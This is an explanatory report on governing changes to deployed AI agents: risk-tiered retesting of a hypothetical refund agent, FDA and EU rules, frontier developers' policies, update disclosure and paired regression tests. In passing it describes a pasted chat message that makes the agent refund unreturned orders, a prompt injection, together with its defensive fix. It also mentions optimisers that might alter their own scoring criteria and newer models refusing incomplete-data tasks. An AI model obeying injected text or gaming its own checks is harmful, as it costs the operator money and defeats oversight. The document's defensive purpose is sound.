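Srivastava grades the independence of evidence in four levels, according to who does the assessment. The lowest is the team that builds or runs the system, followed by a separate team under the same management, then a department with its own reporting line. The highest is an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, his rules don't accept evidence from the lowest level alone. They also require the person who authorises the system to be someone other than the evaluation owner or the business owner. A small shop has no independent department, so it would probably have to hire someone for this route.

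Staff should choose the route before they see any test results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes assigning each change to a risk tier before evaluation. The tier determines who must approve the change, the size and length of its trial release, and who may reverse it, but it can't change what the results mean. If staff could choose the route after testing, a team whose new model failed the 2% limit could reclassify the change as minor and say it needed only a spot check.

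Srivastava has proposed a study of whether his rules would block decisions that experts consider unsupported without also blocking many good ones, but nobody has run it.

### Six changes to the refund agent

| Change | Route | Evidence before release | Approver | Stricter if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix in the prompt | Targeted retest | Fixed cases for each rule in the edited paragraph, run several times | Test lead | Any decision changes |
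| New policy document | Targeted retest | New answer key; questions about the new policy; questions that now retrieve different passages | Test lead | The document creates a new kind of refund |
| New model version | Full retest | 1,000 graded conversations, adversarial and multi-turn tests, inspection of actions | Owner and test lead | The new version has new tools, or requests over-limit refunds more often |
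| Refund limit raised from €200 to €400 | Independent assessment | New limit claim, code review, requests just below and above €400, estimate of fraud losses | Senior manager | Nobody can put a ceiling on the losses |
| Replaced card-number filter | Independent assessment | Planted card numbers in many formats, ordinary replies that should pass, whole conversations | Senior manager | It misses numbers that the old filter caught |
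| Provider's retirement notice | Record only now; full retest of the successor | The date in the record, then the same evidence as for a new model | Record keeper now; owner and test lead for the successor | No successor passes before the date |

The row for spelling fixes is the most open to dispute. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* treats wording changes as low impact if they leave permissions and tools unchanged. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which draws on risk management in banks, would require validation for every edit to an agent's system prompt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also warns that even minor prompt edits can alter an agent's behaviour. A small test is a reasonable compromise, and it also guards against corrections that accidentally reverse a rule, as changing "now" to "not" can.

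A new policy document can affect questions on other subjects, because the agent receives only four passages per question and a new passage may push out an old one. Staff can check for this without running the model, by running the document search on all the stored test questions before and after the change. They then retest the questions that retrieve different passages. The person who uploads the document may not realise that this changes the agent. Zhou points out that new documents can alter behaviour without visibly changing the application's code.

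Raising the refund limit changes one of the shop's claims, and tests of the old claim can't show whether the new one holds. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent skill tested for refunds of up to $100 receives a request for $150 in a region with a different policy. The check of the payment tool's data format is still useful if the format and its meaning haven't changed. The tests up to $100 don't cover the new amount, and the evidence that refunds didn't need a supervisor's approval doesn't apply under that region's policy.

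What the shop can learn from its logs about a replacement filter depends on what the filter does after it blocks a reply. If it ends the conversation, replaying old conversations shows where it would have acted. If it asks the agent to try again, the logs can't show what the agent would have written next. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with an agent that ran commands in an isolated test environment. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether to accept either of two safety gates that allowed retries. When they restarted only the blocked runs from saved states, they reached the same decisions as live tests, with about half as many calls to the agent. The shop should therefore save the state of its test conversations before it needs to replace a filter.

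The retirement notice doesn't change the running agent, but it sets a deadline. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) treats a migration forced by the provider as a release that the customer has to verify again. The shop can refuse a particular successor but not the retirement, so it should start testing early enough to try another model or arrange for staff to take over.

### Live work while evidence is out of date

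When the shop proposes a change, customers can stay on the old version until the new one passes. A change that has already happened, such as an unannounced update by the provider, is harder to handle because customers are already using a system for which the evidence is out of date.

Returning to the old version is the simplest answer, but it doesn't help if the provider has withdrawn that version or if staff have discovered a weakness that both versions share.

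The shop can also narrow the agent's permissions, for example by lowering the refund limit to €50 on the server, but the restriction must prevent the harm in question. Under Srivastava's rules, if a claim about serious harm has failed or is unresolved, the operator may continue only with a tested control outside the model that stops the harm from reaching people. Sending the agent only 5% of conversations doesn't meet this condition, because fewer people are exposed but those who are have no protection.

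A restriction can cause new mistakes. If the server's refund limit drops to €50 but the prompt still lets the agent offer up to €200, the agent may promise refunds that the server won't issue. The shop should update the prompt at the same time as the limit and test a few conversations about refunds between €50 and €200.

The shop could also require staff to approve every refund, but with 300 refunds a day at four minutes each, this would take 20 hours of staff time a day. Staff might then approve requests without reading them. Srivastava gives human approval credit only after someone has tested it with planted errors at a realistic workload. If staff catch 27 of 30 planted errors, the shop has some evidence that approval works at that pace. Approval gives no protection if staff can't block a refund. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that a person who takes over needs to know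 the current state, the detected hazard, the available actions and how much time is left.

Having staff approve refunds doesn't protect the policy claim, because the agent can still give customers wrong information. To protect that claim, staff would have to read the agent's replies before they are sent, or the shop would have to route refund questions away from the agent.

### Testing the fallback and the routing rule

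A fallback model needs its own test evidence. Badagi and colleagues count adding a fallback as a model change, so they want every prompt tested with it. They also want a separate test for each way of recovering from a fault; seeing a recovery happen during other tests doesn't count as evaluating it.

The shop should therefore run its acceptance cases on the fallback, then test the switch from the main model. Suppose the main model requests an €80 refund and the connection fails before confirmation arrives. The fallback finds no confirmation in the conversation and requests the refund again. Both models have followed their instructions, but the customer may receive €160. To check for this, the tester breaks the connection after the refund goes through but before confirmation arrives, then sees whether the server rejects the second request.

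Average results can hide a poor fallback. If the main model misstates the policy in 1% of conversations and the fallback does so in 6%, the overall rate stays below 2% as long as the fallback handles less than a fifth of conversations. During an outage, though, every customer faces the 6% rate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends setting separate, explicit limits on what a degraded mode may do. For example, the shop could let the fallback answer delivery questions and leave refunds to staff.

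A new routing rule is also a change to the configuration. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists routing changes among those that may require reviewing an agent's authority, though it doesn't call for complete reauthorisation after every change. A routing change can make a test result inapplicable even when no model changes, because it alters which requests each model receives. The agent that failed on 5% of gift returns had an overall failure rate of only 1.08% because gift returns were rare. If a new rule sent it only gift returns, its failure rate would be 5%. The shop needs to test each model on the requests it will now receive and check how often the router misroutes requests.

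### Isolating or combining changes

Badagi and colleagues distinguish a change of model, a change of prompt and a change of both. When the model changes, the team retests every prompt. When a prompt changes, the team tests it and any later prompts that depend on its output. When both change, the team tests the new model first, then the new prompts, and then validates the combination.

When two parts of a system change together, an end-to-end test alone is not enough, because it may not show which step made the final answer worse. A single customer question may pass through separate prompts for a safety check, classification, rewriting the search query, answering and formatting.

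Isolating the effect of each change takes extra tests. If the shop changes the model, the prompt and the filter, there are eight possible combinations of old and new parts. Introducing one change at a time requires only three tests, the last of which covers the final combination. If the shop releases each intermediate version to customers, it needs a full test each time. It can save money by keeping the first two versions away from customers, testing them on small samples and running the full test only on the final version.

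The final test matters because changes can interact. Suppose the old model misstates the policy in 1% of conversations with the old prompt and 1.8% with the new prompt, while the new model does so in 2.6% with the old prompt. The new model could still have a rate of 0.9% with the new prompt, because staff wrote that prompt for it. Two changes that each pass alone can also fail together. The shop should use the isolated results to locate problems, but base its release decision on the exact combination that customers will use.

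Some changes have to be tested together. If the new model can't use the old tool format, testing it with the old tool definition only shows that it can't call the tool. The team then has to test both changes at once, so it learns less about which one caused any difference.

### Emergency fixes

An emergency procedure lets the shop release a fix first and review it afterwards. FedRAMP permits this even for transformative changes. The provider must still follow its other procedures and notify those affected. After the release, it must submit the material normally required in advance and complete the assessment. The shop also needs a firm deadline for the review, such as two working days, or the review may never happen.

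*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets different approval rules for tightening and loosening a policy. One authorised person can lower a limit or remove a permission immediately and notify the others afterwards, but raising a limit needs two signatures beforehand. The argument is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. Refusals can still hurt customers who are owed money, so the model also tracks the effect on availability. The shop should have staff ready to pay those customers by hand.

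Suppose staff discover on a Saturday that a message pasted into the chat makes the agent refund orders that the customer never returned. They can switch off the refund tool immediately. If they also want to add a warning to the prompt, they should first run a short set of fixed cases, because the new line could affect any reply. They record the fix with a reason, an approver and an expiry date, which Srivastava requires for any exception to his rules. The exception doesn't change the status of the evidence. If nobody has reviewed the new prompt by the expiry date, the refund tool should stay off.

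### How routing fails

A team can avoid a strict review by splitting a change into small pieces. Ten prompt edits that each raise the failure rate by a tenth of a percentage point would take it from 1% to 2%, and a test of 1,000 conversations couldn't reliably detect the effect of any one edit. The organisation should compare each edited version with the last version that passed a full test, and require another full test after a fixed number of edits.

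A change labelled "minor" gets less review, so the person who proposes a change shouldn't choose its route. Somebody else should also recheck a random sample of the changes marked "record only". The same risk exists when software proposes the changes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires such proposals to go through the normal release process and forbids an optimiser to alter the criteria used to score it.

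Other changes never enter the procedure because nobody files them. Even when programmers document a change, they may not explain it. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined 204 notes about prompt changes in public software projects and classed some as "general" because they said little about the purpose of the change. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) recommends detecting changes rather than relying on people to report them, since a provider's update may leave no entry in the team's records. *Recursive Governance* proposes comparing the running prompt's fingerprint with the approved prompt's every time somebody uses the agent, and suspending the agent if they differ. This would catch an unfiled prompt edit but not a new model behind the provider's interface. To catch a new model, the shop still needs the statistical checks on the agent's answers. The shop also has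 to decide in advance who will answer customers while the agent is suspended.

Approval can also become a formality. An approver who receives thirty requests in an afternoon can't read every test report, and one whose manager overrules every refusal has no real authority. Srivastava suggests escalating when monitoring produces more warnings than reviewers can handle, and the shop could do the same with change requests. It can also test its approvers by occasionally submitting a harmless dummy request with a deliberate fault, such as a test report that cites the wrong configuration record. If approvers repeatedly let these through, the shop should reduce their workload or appoint someone with enough time and authority to refuse.

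## When laws and published policies require a new assessment

The shop can choose its own review routes because no regulator approves refund agents. Medical device makers have less freedom because US rules generally require a new application before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The European Union, California and the leading AI developers have each set their own criteria for which changes need new evidence.

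A hypothetical product makes these lines easier to compare. A company sells hospitals a tool that uses another firm's language model to summarise patients' records for doctors. An engineer adds "Keep each summary under 100 words" to the prompt. Doctors like the shorter summaries, but some no longer mention the patient's allergies.

### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

Until recently, a manufacturer that retrained the model in a medical device usually had to apply for approval again. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, write that approval was slow and expensive, so companies rarely updated their products and hospitals went on using obsolete models. They cite a finding that manufacturers reported updates with new data for only 2% of AI devices approved in the US, although some companies may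 have updated without reporting it.

A *predetermined change control plan* allows a regulator to approve specified later changes together with the device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a plan have three parts, which FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
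2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer fixes in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the risks under control.

FDA's edition of August 2025 recommends the same three parts. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, gives its date as 18 August.

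Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without another application if it follows the protocol. If the new version fails its test because of the planned change, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This prevents a company from repeating the test until a bad version passes by luck.

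The FDA also wants each new version compared with the previous version and the original, so that a series of small losses can't build up unnoticed. Similarly, if another manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a marketed device with a change control plan, it must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

### A permitted change and a forbidden one

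In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows it to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but the retrained model's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's. To use made-up numbers, if the original detected 90% of emergencies and the margin were two percentage points, the retrained model would have to detect at least 88%.

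In the permitted case, the manufacturer retrains the model on new data and tests it as the protocol requires. False alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The manufacturer doesn't need a new application, but it updates the label, tells users and documents the change.

In the forbidden case, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it starts and wants to advertise this. The FDA requires a new application, even though nothing has become worse, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

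A planned change can also require a new application if the manufacturer doesn't test it as the protocol specifies. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new application because it has to use a different method from the one in the protocol to establish the correct answers.

The plan can set a specification instead of naming every future component. For example, software that examines skin lesions could run on any phone or tablet whose camera meets a stated minimum, if it passes the agreed tests. The plan would not cover a heat-sensing camera. It also would not cover a version for patients instead of doctors, because the original risk analysis assumed a professional user.

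Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself also usually requires a new application. The guidance is not binding, but it rests on binding law, and a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be unable to sell the device legally.

The maker of the summarising tool could have listed "changes to summary length" in a plan, with a test that counts missing allergies. The 100-word limit would then have failed the test and not been released to hospitals. Without such an entry, the company has to decide whether the edit could significantly affect safety, and an engineer who sees it as a change of style may not consider that question.

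Even a good plan leaves some difficult decisions to the manufacturer. González and colleagues point out that neither the US nor the EU rules define what counts as an improvement or a deterioration. A retrained model may do better for one group of patients and worse for another. They want the manufacturer to decide before approval how it will weigh such results.

### Devices built on somebody else's language model

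A company can plan its own retraining but can't fully plan a model supplier's changes. The FDA asked for advice on this problem in a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, and is taking comments until 19 October. The paper has 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

Under the approach in the paper, a manufacturer would test a modified device on the same capabilities it tested before the device went on sale. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes a change control plan as one way to arrange this. The FDA also raises the possibility of accepting more monitoring after release in place of some study beforehand. This could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for drift. Question 24 concerns updates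 to another company's foundation model, the general model on which a product is built.

Lenz lists "foundation model device master files" among the paper's topics. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential information without showing it to the device maker. It could help the agency assess the model inside the summarising tool, but the tool's maker would still need to hear about each update in time to run its own tests.

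The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed similar cases with companies, clinicians and researchers at a workshop on 11 February 2026. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes the participants' views and is not agency policy. The MHRA supports the use of change control plans, but UK law does not yet formally provide for them.

One product at the workshop was a real tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. The participants thought a plan could probably cover refinements to its prompt, if the manufacturer documented them and performance stayed within set bounds. They thought moving to a new version of the foundation model would usually need a separate assessment. Adding trusted documents to the material the model reads might improve the summaries, but they wanted a structured evaluation of that change too.

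The condition about performance matters much more than the label "prompt refinement". Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a prompt reduced a medical model's unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, according to a model that graded the answers. The same prompt reduced correct diagnoses by between 2 and 58 points, depending on the model. A team that tested only for overconfidence would have missed the drop in correct diagnoses, and a team that tested the prompt on one model could not have relied on the result for another.

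The workshop participants also doubted that a device's intended purpose is a clear enough boundary by itself. A manufacturer that says its tool is for "all patients" can start using it on a very different group without changing the stated purpose. Participants broadly agreed that moving from adults to children would probably need reassessment. They wanted plans to track the combined effect of small updates and to exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer can't monitor.

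Human oversight can weaken even when the AI system has not been updated. Doctors may check summaries carefully in the first month but skim them after a year of good results, which weakens the safeguard that the approval relied on. The participants suggested watching for signs such as shorter review times, but recognised that doctors may also become faster for good reasons.

### Substantial modification in EU law

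The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, whose purpose could endanger people's safety or rights. Before selling such a system, a provider must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later *substantial modification* requires a new assessment under Article 43(4).

Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the intended purpose for which the system was assessed also counts. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists examples of both. Extending a medical tool to a new condition changes its purpose, and so does turning advice for a human into an automated decision. An unplanned update that materially reduces accuracy can affect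 compliance, as can a change that weakens human oversight or cybersecurity.

The Act exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Such a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, included it in the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could describe how it will retrain a model every three months and how much the model's performance may change. As with an FDA plan, the company has to define the permitted changes before it makes them.

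If the summarising tool counted as high-risk, the 100-word edit would not change its purpose, so whether it needed a new assessment would depend on whether the missing allergies affected compliance. The Act sets no general limit on how much accuracy a system may lose. But Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and it would be hard to argue that a drop below the declared level did not affect compliance. If the provider had declared only how often summaries contained false statements, the tool could still meet that figure while leaving out more true ones.

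An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *The National Law Review* reported the new dates that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Who answers for a modified general-purpose model

The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute (amount of calculation) used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

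Few customers will use more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company would have to use more than 10²⁵ on its own changes. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on a few thousand records would use a tiny fraction of that, and a prompt edit involves no training. The threshold determines who has to document a model, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed, since the fine-tuning experiments described earlier altered behaviour with small sets of examples.

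The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, has more flexible triggers. It asks developers of the most capable models to write a report explaining why they consider a model's severe risks acceptable. Signatories have to update the report if they have reason to believe something has materially undermined this explanation. The cause might be a new capability, a different use of the model, a serious incident or a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

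### Frontier developers and California's SB 53

Developers of the most capable models (frontier models) have published policies on when to test again. Early versions relied heavily on compute and time. Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

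A developer can apply triggers based on training compute before it knows what a new model can do, which is useful because dangerous abilities may appear during training. But abilities can also grow without further training, as GPT-6 Astra's results with two different harnesses showed. A compute trigger would not distinguish between those two configurations.

Later policies depend more on judgement. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 calls for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also covers deployment changes, such as releasing an existing model's weights, that make the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. This last condition is close to the impact analysis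 done in change control.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They must also review those frameworks at least once a year.

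Leaving the definition to each company has an advantage, because a legislature would struggle to write a technical threshold that stayed sensible for long. But two companies could then make the same change and only one would have to publish a report. Readers can at least compare each company's published criteria with what it does.

These rules mainly concern catastrophic harm, such as help with building weapons. A developer could comply with all of them and still release an update that makes its model worse at mentioning allergies. The maker of the summarising tool therefore can't treat a new transparency report, or the absence of one, as evidence about its own product.

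### Generative AI and US banking guidance

For years, US banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 when validating the models they use for lending and other decisions. The interagency guidance that replaced it in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, as Srivastava points out.

A bank can therefore consult the guidance on validation and monitoring when it changes a conventional credit-scoring model, but the guidance doesn't specify when an edit to a customer-service agent's prompt requires a new assessment. Other laws still apply to the agent, and the bank may choose to follow the same validation and monitoring practices, but it has to write its own rule for when an edit requires testing.

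### Five triggers and one line in a prompt

The rules described so far use five main kinds of trigger. The table applies each to the line "Keep each summary under 100 words", assuming this line causes some summaries to omit allergies.

| Trigger | Where it appears | Does the edit set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | FDA plans, EU rules for high-risk systems | No. The tool still summarises records for doctors |
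| Performance | FDA plans, EU accuracy requirements, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | Under the medical rules, yes, if a test counts missing facts. The framework looks for gains in ability, so no |
| Risk | FDA rules, EU Code of Practice | Under the FDA rules, yes, if someone recognises the danger of a missing allergy. The Code concerns much larger harms, so no |
| Compute | European Commission's guidelines, Anthropic's earlier policy | No. Nobody trained the model |
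| Time elapsed | EU Code of Practice, Anthropic's earlier policy | Not when the engineer makes the edit. A six-monthly review of the tool could find it later |

A change in performance is the most direct trigger for a new assessment of this edit, but the company has to test the new prompt to find out whether performance has changed. An FDA plan solves this problem for the changes it lists, because the manufacturer runs the test before every release.

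For other prompt edits, the company can run a short fixed test each time. The test might contain 50 invented records, each listing a serious allergy. If the tool omits even a few of the allergies when using the edited prompt, the company finds the problem before a doctor does. Passing would not show that the tool is safe in general, so a larger change would still need the full assessment.

The other triggers are useful for different changes. If a hospital begins using the tool on children, its results on adult records may stay just as good, so only a rule about intended use would prompt anyone to collect new evidence. A scheduled review might reveal that the supplier had updated the model without notice. A rise in training compute could justify a wide search for new abilities before anyone knows which ones to test for.

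### Whether to tell users about every change

Some changes need no new assessment but still affect how people should use a system. Before the 100-word limit, a doctor may have learned that the tool always mentioned a serious allergy, and reasonably concluded from a summary without one that the patient had none. That conclusion is now unsafe because the tool may omit a serious allergy to stay within the limit, but nobody told her this.

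Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem *update opacity*. It arises when an expert user can't tell why the new version of a system gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Sometimes nobody has recorded the relevant change. In other cases a record exists, but it is too technical to help, or the user, such as a doctor in an emergency department, can't get at it in time.

There are good reasons to tell users about every change. People base their trust on experience with a system, and a silent update can make that experience misleading. A provider that discloses only the changes it thinks matter may leave out a detail that looks trivial to an engineer but that a doctor relies on. A complete list also helps investigators, who need to know which version was running when something went wrong.

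Ferrario and Hatherley reject notifying every user of every change. Systems change often, and a user who receives forty notices a month will probably stop reading them, even important ones such as a notice about allergies. Many notices would also mean nothing to their readers. A doctor, for example, gains little from learning that overnight retraining changed the model's weights. Freezing the system would avoid the notices, but its performance would deteriorate as patients and medical practice changed.

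They propose telling users about changes that pass a threshold of importance. The provider first chooses several qualities to measure, such as accuracy, security and the effectiveness of human oversight. At time *t* it collects the measurements in a list, $\mathbf{m}(t)$, and a rule *L* assigns that list to one of a few levels:

$$T(t) = L(\mathbf{m}(t))$$

A change of level calls for a formal response, which may be a new assessment or a return to the old version. In the simplest example, the provider measures only accuracy, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 separate three levels. Having a few broad levels prevents small fluctuations from constantly triggering reassessment, although a system whose accuracy hovers around 0.9 could still keep crossing the boundary.

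Users may need to hear about a change even when the level stays the same. If accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.91, the system would remain in the top level, but its errors would rise from 3 to 9 in every 100 cases. A doctor who checks one summary in twenty might reasonably start checking more. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore want each level to have a separate threshold for disclosure, and this threshold can differ between groups of users.

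The proposal works only as well as the provider's choice of measurements. If the provider doesn't measure missing allergies, the 100-word limit won't cross any threshold and no doctor will receive a notice. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can settle which measurements and thresholds are right, so they want providers to justify and document their choices.

The provider can resolve much of the disagreement by keeping a complete log and sending notices only for important changes. The hospital's safety team can read the log, and an investigator can search it later. The doctor receives a notice describing the effect, such as "Summaries are now shorter and may omit allergies, so check the record." A provider that knows enough to write this notice should fix the prompt instead. In line with this arrangement, the FDA's labelling advice is to describe the changes the manufacturer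 has made and the device's current performance. The FDA suggests a version history as one way to inform users, and advises against listing changes that the available version doesn't yet contain, because this could mislead people. Participants in the MHRA workshop asked for guidance on which changes should trigger a notice automatically and which a manufacturer could announce more passively.

Most customers talk to the refund agent once, so they have no habits that an update could disrupt. They need correct answers more than a history of the prompt. Staff who approve its refunds learn which requests usually deserve a second look, and the shop should tell them when that pattern changes. The shop itself needs to hear about every change its model provider makes, including those the provider considers minor.

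## Comparing the new version with the old

The acceptance test shows whether a new version of the refund agent keeps its policy mistakes below 2%, but not whether it makes mistakes the old version didn't. Two versions can have the same failure rate but fail different customers, so staff run both on the same cases and look for regressions.

### Comparing outcomes instead of wording

In conventional software, a regression test often stores the old output and fails if the new output differs by a single character. In *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility*, Ueno, Kogo and colleagues (2025) ask whether such tests still make sense when a language model never repeats an answer exactly. The tests would fail on almost every case for the refund agent, even if nothing had changed, because equally good answers can be worded differently, such as "You have 30 days to return the coat" and "We accept returns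 for 30 days after delivery".

Staff write down the constraints that any acceptable reply must meet and check both versions of the system against them. For example, a reply about returning a coat must give the 30-day return period and say that goods must be unused, and it must not promise a payment date. After a refund request, the payment records must show exactly one refund of the right amount.

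*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls a set of such requirements a production contract. Its example is an assistant that writes code for servers. More than 95% of the assistant's database code must pass the tests, all of its JSON (a text format that programs read) must be valid, and a security audit must find no violations. Each requirement has its own threshold, so good database code can't make up for invalid JSON.

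A contract also determines whether a change of format counts as a regression. Chishti and colleagues cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Critics pointed out formatting marks in the code, which may partly explain the drop. A programmer who copies the code by hand can delete the marks, but if another program runs the code automatically, the marks will stop the code from working, and that program's owner should count them as a failure.

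A fair comparison uses the same cases, customer accounts, number of runs and grader for both versions, so that only the version differs. If the old version is no longer available, staff can regrade its stored transcripts alongside the new ones, without telling the grader which version wrote each one. The grader may still prefer one model's style, so people should read some of the cases where the versions differ.

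### A paired comparison of 1,000 cases

Suppose the shop has a suite of 1,000 cases that mixes ordinary requests with attacks and long conversations, so the pass rates are lower than in the acceptance test. The old version passes 920 and the new one 930:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 875 | 45 | 920 |
| Old version fails | 55 | 25 | 80 |
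| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The gain is ten cases, or 1.0 percentage point. In a *paired comparison*, staff use the fact that both versions faced the same cases. The versions agree on 900 of them, so the uncertainty about the gain comes almost entirely from the other 100. If *b* cases newly fail, *c* newly pass and there are *n* cases in all, the gain and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

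The standard error here is also 1.0 point, so the 95% interval, $d \pm 1.96\,SE$, runs from about −1.0 to +3.0 points. If staff had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the interval would have been wider, from −1.3 to +3.3, because one version might have been given easier cases by chance.

The interval includes zero, so the shop can't claim that the new version is better. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact test for proposed updates, and that test leads to the same conclusion here. If the versions were equally good, each of the 100 cases on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of 55 or more favouring the new version would be 18%.

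But the shop is changing models because the provider is retiring the old one, so it only needs a good reason to believe that the new version is not much worse. The *non-inferiority margin* is the largest loss the shop will accept, and the shop has to choose it before the test. With a margin of 2 points, the new version passes, since the lower end of the interval is 1.0 point below zero. With a margin of half a point, it would fail, even though it scored higher than the old version.

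Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence than showing that any loss is smaller than the margin. A test of 50 cases would probably find no significant difference, because it could detect only a very large loss. To meet the margin, the shop has to run enough cases to rule out the loss it cares about. If the suite matched real use, a loss of 2 percentage points would mean 200 more failures in every 10,000 conversations, and the manager who sets the margin should be willing to defend that number.

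Some of the 45 new failures are probably due to chance. For example, if 200 of the cases are unstable and a version passes each of them 80% of the time, staff who ran this version twice without changing anything could expect 32 cases to pass and then fail, and another 32 to fail and then pass. They should therefore compare the old version with itself at least once, to learn how many results flip by chance. To check a particular new failure, they can run the case ten more times on each version. They should count only these later runs, because they chose the case for its bad first result.

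### Twelve failures among the refund-limit cases

Eighty of the 1,000 cases test the €200 limit. In one of them, a customer asks for a refund of €240, and the agent should say that a member of staff has to handle it. The old version passed all 80, but the new version failed 12, which are among the 45 new failures.

This group's pass rate has dropped from 100% to 85%, a loss of 12 cases. If the new failures had been spread evenly over the suite, the group would have contained three or four of them. By the same formula as before, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 7 to 23 points, far outside the margin. The overall score doesn't show this drop because 33 of the other 920 cases newly fail and 55 newly pass, a net gain of 22 that outweighs the loss of 12.

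The release should stop here because the agent now promises customers money that they won't receive. Better answers about delivery times don't help those customers. The server still blocks every refund above €200, so the claim about the refund limit holds.

Staff should name the important groups before the test. If they search through fifty groups afterwards, a few will look worse by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation in this example, because 12 coin tosses all land heads only about once in 4,096 attempts. Even with fifty groups, the chance of at least one such result would be about 1%.

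A group of 80 cases is too small for a 2-point margin. If two equally good versions gave different results on 5% of the cases, the shop would need about 480 cases to rule out a loss of 2 points. For a small but important group, it is more practical to have a person read every new failure and to stop the release if repeated runs confirm any of them.

### Regressions that researchers have measured

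Published comparisons of real updates have found the same pattern of local losses, though few of these comparisons are large or concern agents. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The prompts covered authentication, checking data and producing structured output. The researchers ran each prompt three to five times, executed the code where they could and inspected the rest by hand.

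Database and authentication code stayed stable from model to model, while tasks involving JSON changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested objects. Newer models were sometimes worse at a task than older ones. For example, Haiku 3.5 produced JSON for a prompt with missing data, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Whether the empty result is a regression depends on the contract, since some programs should refuse incomplete data.

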